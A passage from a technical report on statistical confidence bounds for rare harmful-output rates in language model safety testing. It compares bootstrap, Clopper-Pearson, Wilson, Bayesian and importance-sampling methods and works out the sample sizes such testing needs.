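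Redrawing a resample whenever it is empty gives the same result, because the remaining resamples have the same distribution. A tester can check for either problem by counting the resamples with zero standard deviation. If their share of the total exceeds α, the data cannot support a finite studentised bound at that level.

### Substituting an exact interval

Another solution is to use a different formula when the count is small. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard, 2021) compares 55 interval methods, including several bootstraps calculated without simulation. They found that division by zero made the studentised interval impossible to compute when there were four or fewer failures (or four or fewer successes), and used the Clopper-Pearson interval in those cases. Their intervals were two-sided at 95 percent, with 2.5 percent in each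 tail. By the calculation above, four failures give a finite upper limit at that level, so their rule is one count stricter than necessary.

With this substitution, the studentised bootstrap was less biased than the percentile and basic bootstraps. Those two had errors of the same order as the Wald interval's, and the basic bootstrap did even worse than Wald. Gillibert and colleagues averaged these errors over true rates that varied somewhat between experiments, which smooths out the jumps in coverage. They still judged the studentised bootstrap less efficient than the better methods designed for proportions.

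The same rule can be applied to the one-sided 95 percent bound, using Clopper-Pearson for zero to four failures and the bootstrap for five or more. The combined bound rises with each additional failure. It covers the true rate in every evaluation at λ = 1, in 95 percent at λ = 3, in 96 percent at λ = 5 and in 97 percent at λ = 7. Coverage falls to 93 percent at λ = 10 because the bootstrap bound after five failures is only 9.7, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound of 10.5 would have covered the true rate.

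These results are respectable, but the bootstrap contributes little to them. When one failure is expected, five or more occur in fewer than one in 250 evaluations, so the combined bound is almost always the exact bound. Pires and Amado made a more limited substitution, replacing their percentile intervals only for samples with no failures or only failures. They call the Wald interval's zero length "something an applied statistician will be reluctant to present", and the percentile interval also has zero length for these samples.

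### Worst-case coverage is zero

Because the bootstrap breaks down at k = 0, the percentile bootstrap interval for a proportion has a worst-case coverage of zero at any sample size. Worst-case coverage is the lowest value that coverage approaches across all possible true rates. *A note on bootstrap confidence intervals for proportions* (Wang, 2013) proves this result and extends it to other types of bootstrap interval, and to the difference, relative risk and odds ratio of two proportions.

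The studentised interval's coverage falls towards zero at low rates for the same reason as the Wald interval's. Both intervals shrink to the single point zero when k = 0, so their coverage cannot exceed 1 − e^(−λ), which approaches zero as p does. A larger n moves the problem to lower rates, but no sample size, confidence level or number of resamples removes it. This matters to testers because the safest models have these low rates. Coverage is still good above λ = 3, and the limit no longer applies if the tester uses an exact interval when k = 0.

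Wang, Yu and Zhang (2019), in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size*, calculated the exact coverage of percentile intervals at every p, including the effect of using a limited number of resamples. With 200 observations and 10,000 resamples, the coverage of a nominal 90 percent interval fluctuated around 90 percent for most values of p. With 100 resamples, it was below 90 percent for most values of p. Worst-case coverage was zero with either number of resamples.

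Wang and colleagues also tried an estimate that is never zero. They replaced k/n with the centre of the Wilson interval for a proportion, (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half, and bootstrapped that. A sample without failures then no longer produces a single point, but the worst-case coverage remained zero because the interval can now be too high instead of too low. No resampled estimate can be lower than (z²/2)/(n + z²), so the interval never contains a rate below that value. For a two-sided 90 percent interval with 10,000 outputs, this floor is 1.35 in 10,000, so the interval would always miss a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

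In the shifted version, the pull towards one half grows with the confidence level, because z does, so raising the nominal level can reduce coverage. With 10 observations and 10,000 resamples, the coverage averaged over all values of p fell from 69 percent at a nominal level of 80 percent to 48 percent at 99.9 percent.

### Counts with more than two values

Infinite bounds can also occur with data other than zeros and ones. Owen looked for them in simulated samples of 2 to 20 observations, using 10,000 samples of each size and two-sided 95 percent intervals. When all n observations are different, the probability that a resample repeats a single value n times is n^(1−n). For the five run times used earlier, that is 0.16 percent, which is too small to affect a 95 percent interval.

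Tied values make such resamples far more common. When each observation was a Poisson count with mean 1, at least one of the 10,000 studentised intervals was infinite at every sample size up to 19, and none was at 20. With geometric counts, which are more skewed, infinite intervals occurred at every size Owen tried. He concluded that discrete data need a bootstrap that never gives an observation zero weight.

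The calculation for failure counts explains both results if k is the number of observations that differ from the most common value. In a sample of 19 with three such observations, a resample misses all three with probability (16/19)^19, or 3.8 percent. This is above the 2.5 percent allowed at each end, so the interval is infinite. With four, the probability is 1.1 percent and the interval is finite. Among 10,000 samples of 19 Poisson counts, only about 0.6 should have three or fewer observations that differ from the most common value. At n = 20 the expected number is about 0.25, so the absence of infinite intervals at that size was partly luck. Owen's geometric counts are zero with probability 63 percent, and about 3 percent of samples of 20 have one to three nonzero values.

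A sample of 20 such counts is therefore much less likely to produce an infinite interval than a safety evaluation of 10,000 outputs with one expected failure, where more than half of the 95 percent bounds are infinite. Empty resamples are less likely when more observations differ from the most common value, but in an evaluation of a safe model nearly all 10,000 observations are the same.

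## Which bounds do better when the data are a plain count of failures?

The bootstrap is most useful when the shape of the distribution behind the data is unknown, but for independent yes-or-no outcomes only the rate p is unknown. Resampling treats the estimate k/n as the true rate, which means a rate of zero after an evaluation with no failures. An evaluator can instead use binomial formulas to test every possible rate against the data. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, points out that the binomial is unusual among statistical models because users can often be sure that it describes their data accurately.

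### Inverting the binomial test

The Clopper-Pearson upper bound comes from testing every candidate rate. For each one, the tester calculates the probability of seeing k failures or fewer, and rejects the candidate if that probability is below α. The bound U is the rate at which the probability equals α:

sum over j = 0, …, k of C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n − j) = α

For k = 0 this reduces to (1 − U)^n = α, the equation behind the rule of three. For four failures in 10,000 outputs, the probability of four or fewer is 10.0 percent if the expected number is 8, 5.5 percent if it is 9 and 5.0 percent if it is 9.15. The 95 percent bound is therefore 9.15 in 10,000. The bound equals the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which can be computed directly in software.

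The bound falls below the true rate only when the tester rejects the true rate, which happens in at most a share α of evaluations. It usually happens less often because counts are whole numbers. With ten expected failures, the probability of four or fewer is 2.9 percent and that of five or fewer is 6.7 percent. At α = 5 percent, the tester therefore rejects the true rate after four or fewer failures but not after five, so the bound misses in 2.9 percent of evaluations. With fewer than three expected failures, even a count of zero has a probability above 5 percent, so the bound never misses. "Exact" therefore refers to the minimum coverage, as Scholz (2007) explains in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*.

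Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, object to this excess coverage. For two-sided intervals, Agresti and Min (2001) show that inverting a single two-sided test instead of two one-sided tests often reduces the excess. An upper bound involves only one tail, so this method does not help here.

No upper bound that has guaranteed coverage and never falls as the number of failures rises can be lower than the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose such a bound were lower for some count k, and take a true rate between the two bounds. Every count of k or fewer would then give a bound below the true rate, and the probability of such a count is above α because the rate is below the Clopper-Pearson bound. The coverage would therefore be below the guaranteed level. Similarly, for two-sided intervals, Thulin and Zwanzig prove in *Exact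 confidence intervals and hypothesis tests* that Clopper-Pearson is optimal among exact intervals that always get shorter when the user accepts a lower confidence level.

### The Wilson bound

The Wilson bound, also called the score bound, keeps the normal approximation but uses the standard error that would hold at the candidate rate, instead of the one estimated from the data. In numbers of failures, it solves λ − k = z√λ, which gives

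U ≈ k + z²/2 + z√(k + z²/4)

With no failures, the Wald bound is zero and the Wilson bound is z², or 2.7 failures at 95 percent confidence. With four failures, the Wilson bound is 8.9.

Cai (2005), in *One-sided confidence intervals in discrete distributions*, found that the one-sided Wilson bound has a systematic bias in coverage, as the Wald bound does. For an upper bound on a small rate, the bias is in the safe direction, because the count has a shorter left tail than the normal distribution the Wilson formula assumes. When k is large, the Wilson bound is about (z² − 1)/6 failures higher than a skewness-corrected bound, or 0.3 failures at 95 percent confidence and 1.4 at 99.9 percent.

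The bias makes the Wilson bound a poor choice at very high confidence levels, where this approximate bound is higher than the exact one. At 99.9 percent confidence, the Wilson bound is 9.5 failures after an evaluation with no failures, while the exact bound is 6.9. After four failures, the bounds are 16.6 and 14.8.

### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian updates a prior distribution for p with the data. If the prior is the beta distribution Beta(a, b), the updated distribution is Beta(k + a, n − k + b). Its 95th percentile is an upper bound that lies above p with 95 percent probability, provided one accepts the prior.

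The uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The resulting distribution has parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, so it is almost the same as the one used for the Clopper-Pearson bound. With 10,000 outputs and zero to four failures, the two bounds differ by about a thousandth of a failure or less. A tester who reports the Clopper-Pearson bound can therefore also interpret it as a Bayesian bound. However, the uniform prior is a strange description of a modern language model, since it assigns the same probability to a failure rate above 50 percent as to one below.

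The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 1/2) puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. It assigns a probability of 0.64 percent to rates below 1 in 10,000, about 64 times as much as the uniform prior. The bound is 1.9 failures after an evaluation with no failures, and 8.5 after one with four. Statisticians describe both priors as uninformative, but the choice between them changes the bound by more than a third when there are no failures and by 4 percent when there are ten.

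### Correcting for skewness without resampling

In 1982, long before computing made resampling routine, Hall published a formula that corrects the Wald bound for skewness. Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, give it as a shift of the Wald bound towards one half, by

(z²/3 + 1/6)(1 − 2p̂)/n

For rare failures at 95 percent confidence, this correction is 1.07 failures. The studentised bootstrap approximates the same correction when k is large, but this method takes only one line of arithmetic.

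The formula still relies on the estimated standard error, which is zero when k = 0. A clean evaluation then gives a bound of 1.07 failures, or 1.07 in 10,000. If the true rate is just above that, 34 percent of evaluations are clean and their bounds are all too low. Cai's formula keeps the next terms of the expansion as well. For rare failures it becomes

U ≈ k + (z²/3 + 1/6) + z√(k + z²/18 + 7/36)

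The extra terms under the square root keep the standard error above zero, so the bound after no failures is 2.0. The Jeffreys bound has the same large-count correction of z²/3 + 1/6 failures. Three methods with quite different origins therefore agree closely once there are a few failures, and all of them remove the skewness error without simulation. The exact bound is about half a failure higher, which is the cost of guaranteeing coverage between the jumps. (The R package ratesci, described in CRAN's *Confidence Intervals and Tests for Comparisons of Binomial Proportions or Poisson Rates* (2026), offers a skewness-corrected version of the Wilson method.)

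The table compares the bounds at 95 percent confidence. The coverage figures are original calculations from the Poisson distribution. The average is over expected numbers of failures spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| Bound | After 0 failures | After 4 failures | Lowest coverage | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.0 | 9.2 | 95% | 97.9% |
| Uniform prior | 3.0 | 9.2 | 95% | 97.9% |
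| Wilson | 2.7 | 8.9 | 93% | 97.4% |
| Cai | 2.0 | 8.5 | 87% | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9 | 8.5 | 85% | 95.5% |
| Hall | 1.1 | 8.4 | 66% | 93.1% |

### Average coverage or guaranteed coverage?

In the table, the Jeffreys bound has the average coverage closest to 95 percent, but Clopper-Pearson is the safest choice in the worst case. Statisticians have argued for decades over which criterion to use, mostly for two-sided intervals.

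Agresti and Coull argue for judging intervals by their average coverage, because most users understand "95 percent" as how often a method is right over many problems, not as its performance at the least favourable rate. When they averaged coverage over all values of p, with 100 observations, the exact interval covered the true rate 96.5 percent of the time, the Wilson interval 95.1 percent and the Wald interval 92.2 percent. With five observations, the averages were 99.0 percent for the exact interval and 95.5 percent for the Wilson interval. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 observations. Bowyer and colleagues preferred Wilson and Bayesian intervals in their language model simulations.

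We can learn little about rare failures from this evidence. Agresti and Coull also averaged over a distribution concentrated on low rates, but its mean was 10 percent. For more than 40 observations, Brown and colleagues consider the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull intervals very similar and prefer Agresti-Coull because it is simple. It is a Wald interval calculated after adding about two successes and two failures. But when an evaluation finds no failures in 10,000 outputs, the upper end of the two-sided 95 percent interval is 3.8 failures per 10,000 for Wilson, 2.5 for Jeffreys and 4.6 for Agresti-Coull.

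The two-sided results also count errors that do not matter for safety along with those that do. Agresti and Coull found that, however large the sample, the coverage of the Wilson interval drops to about 84 percent at certain very low rates, where about 0.18 failures are expected. Most evaluations at such a rate record no failures, and their intervals contain the true rate. But a single failure puts the lower limit above the true rate, an error that a tester who reports only an upper bound cannot make.

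For a claim that a particular model is safe enough, guaranteed coverage is the better criterion. The model has one true rate, and there is no reason to expect the method to do well at that rate. With the Jeffreys bound, a developer would need only 19,200 clean outputs to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, but a model whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would produce that many clean outputs in a row 15 percent of the time. Developers could also choose a sample size at which the bound is most lenient. Thulin notes that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals because their coverage cannot fall below the stated level.

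Because of this guarantee, exact intervals are wider than the best approximate ones, or need more data for the same width, as Thulin also stresses. When an evaluation finds no failures, the exact bound is 56 percent higher than the Jeffreys bound. An organisation that tracks hundreds of failure rates to decide where to look next may reasonably prefer the Jeffreys bound, because its errors in both directions partly cancel over many uses.

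Liu and Kott calculated the exact coverage of one-sided bounds with 30 observations, for rates from 0.001 to 0.999. Clopper-Pearson's coverage never fell below 95 percent. Coverage dropped sharply near both ends of the range for the Hall and Jeffreys bounds. At worst, it fell to 88 percent for Cai's bound and 90.1 percent for Kott and Liu's variant of Hall's formula. As a compromise, Liu and Kott suggest that no upper bound should be lower than 1 − α^(1/n), the exact bound after no failures. For rare failures, this rule makes every entry in the first column of the table 3.0 failures. The lowest coverage then rises from 85 to 90 percent for the Jeffreys bound, from 87 to 91 percent for Cai's and from 66 to 88 percent for Hall's. The remaining shortfall occurs when the true rate is just above the bound for one failure.

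### Can one repair the bootstrap?

Owen changes the resampling so that no resample is empty, which avoids the infinite bounds after one or two failures. Ordinary resampling weights each observation by the number of times the program draws it, and about 37 percent of the weights are zero. Owen instead draws each weight from a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2 and multiplies it by 4. These weights have a mean, variance and skewness of 1, which second-order accuracy requires when the data are smooth. Many are close to zero, but none is exactly zero, so T\* stays finite whenever the data contain at least two different values.

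In Owen's simulations with ten exponential observations, the nominal 95 percent interval with beta weights covered the true mean 93.1 percent of the time and had an average length of 1.52. The ordinary studentised interval covered it 94.2 percent of the time, with an average length of 1.87. BCa intervals were the shortest, averaging 1.17, but covered the mean only 87.7 percent of the time. For samples of 10 to 20 Poisson counts with mean 1, the beta-weighted intervals covered the mean slightly more than 95 percent of the time and were never infinite.

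A finite T\* can still be extremely variable. Owen proves that its mean square is finite if the data contain three distinct values, or two distinct values that each appear at least three times. For failure indicators, this means at least three failures. With fewer, the bound exists but can be very high. After one failure, the upper bound is 13.7 failures, because the calculation divides by the square root of that failure's weight, whose 5 percent quantile is about 0.006. After two failures, the bound is 8.5, so a second failure still lowers it. After no failures, the bound is still zero.

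Smooth bootstrap confidence intervals are built by resampling from a smooth curve fitted to the quantiles of the discrete data. *Smooth bootstrap-based confidence intervals for one binomial proportion and difference of two proportions* (2013) reports that, in simulations for a single proportion, their coverage was comparable to or better than that of established methods. The clearest gains were for the difference between two proportions, so the method may be more useful for comparing two models than for bounding one model's failure rate.

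A simpler repair is to add one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling, then take the ordinary percentile interval. Anglin (2026) tests this in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* for text classification, in which a model sorts texts into categories and researchers check the results against human labels. Anglin simulated 10 to 250 independent texts with true success rates from 50 to 95 percent, and used 2,000 resamples for each interval. At a success rate of 95 percent, the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached its stated coverage of 95 percent. The version with added observations reached it at every success rate and sample size shown, with intervals no wider than those of BCa.

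Anglin still prefers the Agresti-Coull formula for simple proportions because it gives similar coverage with less computation. The added observations are more valuable for the F1 score, which combines how many of the relevant texts a classifier finds with how many of its finds are correct. No standard formula gives an interval for F1. When 10 percent of texts were relevant and the sample contained 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90 percent coverage, while the modified version was almost always at 95 percent.

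The lowest error rate in these simulations was 5 percent, far above the harmful-output rates of interest here. But for a plain count, one can calculate Anglin's bound at any error rate. The added failure raises the count from k to k + 1, so the one-sided 95 percent bound is close to the 95th percentile of a Poisson distribution with mean k + 1. The next table compares this bound with the exact bound and with the bound from Owen's beta weights, all in numbers of failures.

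| Failures k | Clopper-Pearson | Owen's beta weights | One added success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 13.7 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9 |

Anglin's method comes close to the exact bound, and its coverage is about 93 percent or higher for the bounds after zero to ten failures. The agreement depends on the confidence level, however. At 99.9 percent, the method gives a bound of 5 failures after an evaluation with no failures, while the exact bound is 6.9. If the true number is just above 5, the method's bound is too low in 0.7 percent of evaluations, seven times the intended rate. The percentile bootstrap corrects for only part of the skewness, and adding one invented failure does not make up for the rest in the far tail.

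Repairing the bootstrap thus gives either higher bounds than Clopper-Pearson or an approximation to it. Neither version has guaranteed coverage, and both require thousands of resamples, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound is a single beta quantile.

### Bounds on the harm from one prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues apply Clopper-Pearson intervals directly to harmful outputs in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). They fix one prompt and estimate the probability p that a randomly sampled answer is harmful, as judged by a rule or a classifier. This p is narrower than a failure rate over many prompts, but repeated answers to one prompt are independent, so the binomial model fits exactly.

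The experiments limited each method to 1,000 generated tokens (word fragments). Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers in any tabulated setting for Microsoft's Phi-4 or Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The two-sided 95 percent intervals started at zero and had upper ends between 3.8 and 28.4 percent. The interval formula implies that these limits came from about 95 and 11 sampled answers respectively. To bring the upper end down to 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 37,000 answers to a single prompt.

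Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a better lower bound. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer. Their algorithm uses patterns in the model's internal activity to search for likely harmful answers, then adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, so the lower bound holds with certainty, not just with 95 percent confidence. In one Llama experiment, the lower bound was 6 in 10 million, while the Clopper-Pearson interval ran from zero to 4.9 percent.

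A positive lower bound proves that a model can produce harmful answers to the prompt, but it does not help show that harm is rare. The search also returns examples that developers can use in training. The upper limit in that experiment is about 80,000 times the lower limit, and only more sampled answers or a different method for the upper limit would bring it down.

### How many outputs does a safety claim need?

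A tester can also use the exact bound to work out how large an evaluation has to be. To show with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, the upper bound on the expected number of failures, divided by the number of outputs n, must be at most 0.0001. With no failures, this requires 2.996 × 10,000, or about 30,000 outputs. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 outputs, and allowing three raises it to about 77,500.

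The smallest plan takes the least testing but often fails models that are good enough. The table shows the probability that a model passes each test if its true rate is well below the limit.

| Failures allowed | Outputs needed | Passes if true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Passes if true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |

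A model whose harmful-output rate is a tenth of the limit would fail the zero-failure test about a quarter of the time. If its rate were half the limit, it would be more likely to fail than pass even the largest of these tests. To give such a model an 80 percent chance of passing, a tester would have to allow up to 12 failures in about 194,000 outputs.

Testers must choose the plan before they see the results. Suppose a developer tests 30,000 outputs, finds one failure and continues to 47,400 in the hope of finding no more. A model with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5.0 percent chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6 percent chance of passing at the second. The combined error rate is 7.6 percent, even though each stage used a 95 percent bound. A developer who wants the option to continue has to use a stricter confidence level at each stage, which raises the number of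 outputs needed.

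## Does the studentised bootstrap help when outputs carry weights or severity scores?

The exact binomial bound works because p alone determines the distribution of the failure count. p alone is not enough in two useful designs. In the first, a tester who lacks the budget for 30,000 outputs samples from an altered model that fails more often, and weights each failure to correct for the alteration. In the second, a judge scores the severity of each failure, and the tester wants a bound on the average score. In both, a harmless output contributes zero and a failure contributes a positive number W. The total depends on the failure rate and on the distribution of W, which is unknown, so the case for resampling is stronger here than for plain counts.

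Clopper-Pearson can still serve as a fallback when severity scores never exceed 1. The average score is then at most the failure rate, so an upper bound on the rate is also an upper bound on the average. But this treats every mild failure as if it had the maximum severity.

### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a prompt, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The tester draws n answers from the altered model and computes

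p̂ = (1/n) × sum of h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

This is called importance sampling. If an answer x has probability P(x) of one in a million under the original model and Q(x) of one in a thousand under the altered one, its weight P(x)/Q(x) is 0.001. The estimate is right on average, because the altered model produces x with probability Q(x), and Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = P(x). This requires only that the altered model can produce every harmful answer the original can.

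An ideal altered model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model gives them. Every weight would then equal p exactly, so one draw would be enough to find p. Nobody can build such a model without already knowing p, so in practice the weights are uneven.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the method to single prompts. To show why it is needed, they gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They then made less safe versions of five models by changing their internal activity, which requires access to the model weights. A stronger change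 produces more failures but makes the weights on the outputs more uneven, so they searched for the version that gave the least variable estimates.

The importance-sampling estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating rates near 1 in 10,000 took 500 samples. At that rate, directly sampling 500 answers would find no failures 95 percent of the time.

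The match is weaker evidence at the lowest rates. The reference value for each prompt came from 10,000 direct samples, which contain one failure on average when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that these reference values are unreliable, and they left out prompts whose value was zero. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, that excludes 37 percent of prompts, and the remaining reference values are 58 percent too high on average.

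The paper gives no confidence intervals for the weighted estimates, so a tester who wants an upper bound on one needs another source. Its only interval is a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for direct sampling, which shows how noisy a reference value of 1 in 1,000 is. (The upper end is misprinted as 1.8 in 10,000 instead of 1.8 in 1,000.)

### How uneven scores increase skewness

Let λ again be the expected number of failures in the sample, now counted under whichever model the tester draws from. Each output contributes W with probability λ/n and zero otherwise. When failures are rare, its variance is about (λ/n)E[W²] and its third central moment about (λ/n)E[W³]. Both quantities add up over independent outputs, so the total has variance λE[W²] and third moment λE[W³]. Dividing the third moment by the 3/2 power of the variance gives

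skewness of the total = E[W³] / (E[W²]^(3/2) × √λ)

If all failures count equally, the skewness is 1/√λ. If their weights vary, the skewness is 1/√λ multiplied by a factor greater than 1. The effective number of failures, λ × E[W²]³/E[W³]², is then smaller than λ. It is the unweighted count that would have the same skewness.

| Distribution of the scores W | Skewness factor | Effective number when λ = 40 |
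|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.0 | 40 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.3 | 24 |
| Exponential | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Lognormal, τ = 1 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 99% score 1, 1% score 100 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

The lognormal row may be the most relevant to importance sampling. An answer's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so its logarithm is a sum of many terms and could be roughly normal.

In the last row, the rare large scores account for half of the average. With 40 expected failures, the expected total is 79.6, but 67 percent of evaluations contain no score of 100. Those evaluations record about 40 failures that all score 1, and the studentised bootstrap gives a 95 percent bound of about 51. This bound is therefore too low in about two thirds of evaluations, although 40 failures would be enough to bound a plain count well.

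### Theory and simulations

A sum of a Poisson number of random scores is called a compound Poisson sum. Babu, Singh and Yang (2003), in *Edgeworth expansions for compound Poisson processes and the bootstrap*, study such sums using the example of customers who arrive at random and each bring in some revenue. They divide the error of the total by √(sum of W²), which is nearly the usual standard error when failures are rare. Their correction term simplifies to the one for an ordinary mean, with the skewness given above. They prove that the bootstrap reproduces this term, so the remaining error is of smaller order than 1/√λ.

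The proof assumes that the scores have a finite sixth moment and that their distribution has a continuous part. Plain counts fail the second condition, and so do severity scores on a coarse scale, such as those from the judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests, which gives only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Importance weights can take so many different values that the jumps between possible totals mostly disappear. For weighted failures, the error from those jumps therefore no longer obscures the benefit of the bootstrap's skewness correction.

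Babu and colleagues also simulated sums with 40 expected terms, using 10,000 runs for each distribution of scores. For exponential and lognormal scores, the studentised total was strongly skewed to the left, and the bootstrap reproduced this skew almost perfectly. They judged this from histograms and did not report how often the resulting intervals covered the true value.

Auditors have a similar problem. Most claims in an audit are correct, so the overcharge is zero for most of the sample and positive for a few. The normal interval was known to be unreliable for such data. Kvanli, Shen and Deng (1998), in *Construction of confidence intervals for the mean of a population*, replaced it with one that assumes the nonzero amounts follow a normal or exponential distribution. Chen, Chen and Rao (2003), in *Empirical likelihood confidence intervals for the mean of a population*, avoided that assumption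 by using empirical likelihood, which assigns a probability to each observed value. The interval contains every mean that some reasonably likely set of probabilities can produce.

*Empirical likelihood methods for sample survey data* (Rao, 2004) summarises a comparison in which the model-based intervals covered the true mean better than normal ones. Empirical likelihood did better still when the assumed model was wrong, because its lower limits missed the true mean at closer to the stated rate. Auditors seeking to recover money care about that lower limit, but a safety tester needs the upper one. Weighting makes the problem worse because unequal sampling probabilities add to the skewness that the zeros already cause, as Chen, Chen and Chen point out in *Confidence intervals for the mean of a population containing many zero values*.

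Results for the bootstrap on such data are mixed. In simulations of the difference between two means, Zhou and Zhou, in *Empirical Likelihood Intervals for the Mean Difference*, found that empirical likelihood intervals outperformed both normal and bootstrap intervals. Paneru, Padgett and Chen (2018), in *Estimation of Zero-Inflated Population Mean*, report that bootstrap intervals using a model for the excess zeros consistently captured the true mean. Neither result shows how well a one-sided studentised bound works when only a few scores are above zero.

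### Forty failures and four

Suppose a tester draws 500 outputs from an altered model, and the weights of the failures add up to 0.05. The estimated rate is then 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. The table shows one-sided 95 percent bounds, calculated for this report, for four possible sets of weights.

| Failures and their weights | Wald bound, per 10,000 | Studentised bootstrap, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
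| 40: twenty of 0.0005, ten of 0.001, eight of 0.002, two of 0.007 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4: all 0.0125 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 4: 0.005, 0.005, 0.01, 0.03 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| 4: 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0125, 0.0365 | 2.3 | 77 |

With 40 failures the bootstrap gives a reasonable bound. If the weights in the first row were the true distribution, the effective number of failures would be 5.2, and the Wald bound would be too low in about 12 percent of evaluations, twice its miss rate for a plain count of 40. The studentised bootstrap's miss rate would be 8 percent, by a rough calculation. Most of its misses come from the 14 percent of evaluations that draw none of the large weights.

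With four failures, the bootstrap bound depends mainly on the smallest weights, which contribute least to the estimate. In the last row, 1.8 percent of resamples contain no failures, and another 3.6 percent contain only one failure, of weight 0.0005. The standard error of these one-failure resamples is almost zero, so their T\* is about −99, which becomes the 5 percent quantile. Deleting the two failures with tiny weights would lower the estimate by only 2 percent, but it would make the bound infinite because only two failures would remain.

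### A large weight that was never drawn

Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, the first at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and the second at 10 in 10,000. The altered model produces the first kind often but the second at a rate of only 1 in 10,000, so each answer of the second kind would have a weight of 10. In 95 percent of evaluations with 500 outputs from the altered model, no answer of the second kind appears. The estimate is then about 1 in 10,000 and a bootstrap bound might be 1.6 in 10,000, while the true rate is 11 in 10,000.

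Neither resampling nor empirical likelihood can fix this, because both use only values already in the data. The weights of all outputs, including harmless ones, should average 1, which provides a partial check. But in this example the missing answers make up only 0.1 percent of what the original model produces, so the average would fall short by about 0.001, far too small a gap to notice.

The danger is greatest for very low estimates. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, Angell and colleagues estimated a rate of 5 in a trillion, so any harmful answers they drew must have had tiny weights. Direct sampling could hardly confirm a rate that low.

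Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that every method has this difficulty. They considered families of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every mean is possible, and any mixture of two members is also a member. If a confidence set contains the true mean with probability at least 95 percent for every distribution in the family, it also contains any other number with probability at least 95 percent, so it is useless for locating the mean.

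The proof starts with any distribution of severity scores and replaces one score in a million with a huge value M. An evaluation of 10,000 outputs misses M 99 percent of the time, and the data then look the same as before. But the true mean has risen by about M/1,000,000, which can be arbitrarily large. The argument fails only if something limits M. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) applies the result to upper bounds for scores that cannot be negative.

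### Guaranteed bounds for limited scores

Severity scores usually have a limit, because the judge uses a fixed scale. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

U = x̄ + √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

Hoeffding's one-sided bound holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, but its margin is the same whether the scores vary a lot or hardly at all. For 10,000 outputs at 95 percent confidence, the margin is 0.0122.

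The empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the one-sided form as

U = x̄ + √(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

The middle term shrinks when most scores are zero, but the last term does not depend on the scores. For 10,000 outputs, it adds 8.6 in 10,000 to the bound.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2024) construct confidence bounds from bets. To test a candidate mean m, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the scores will be lower than m. Each score x multiplies the capital by 1 + b(m − x), where the stake b is small enough that the capital never becomes negative. If the true mean is m or more, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The tester therefore rejects m if the capital reaches 20. With the largest possible stake, 1/(1 −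 m), a run of n zeros turns the capital into (1 − m)^(−n), which reaches 20 exactly when m is the rule-of-three bound. But a single score of 1 would then reduce the capital to zero, so practical strategies use smaller stakes, which give a somewhat higher bound after a clean evaluation.

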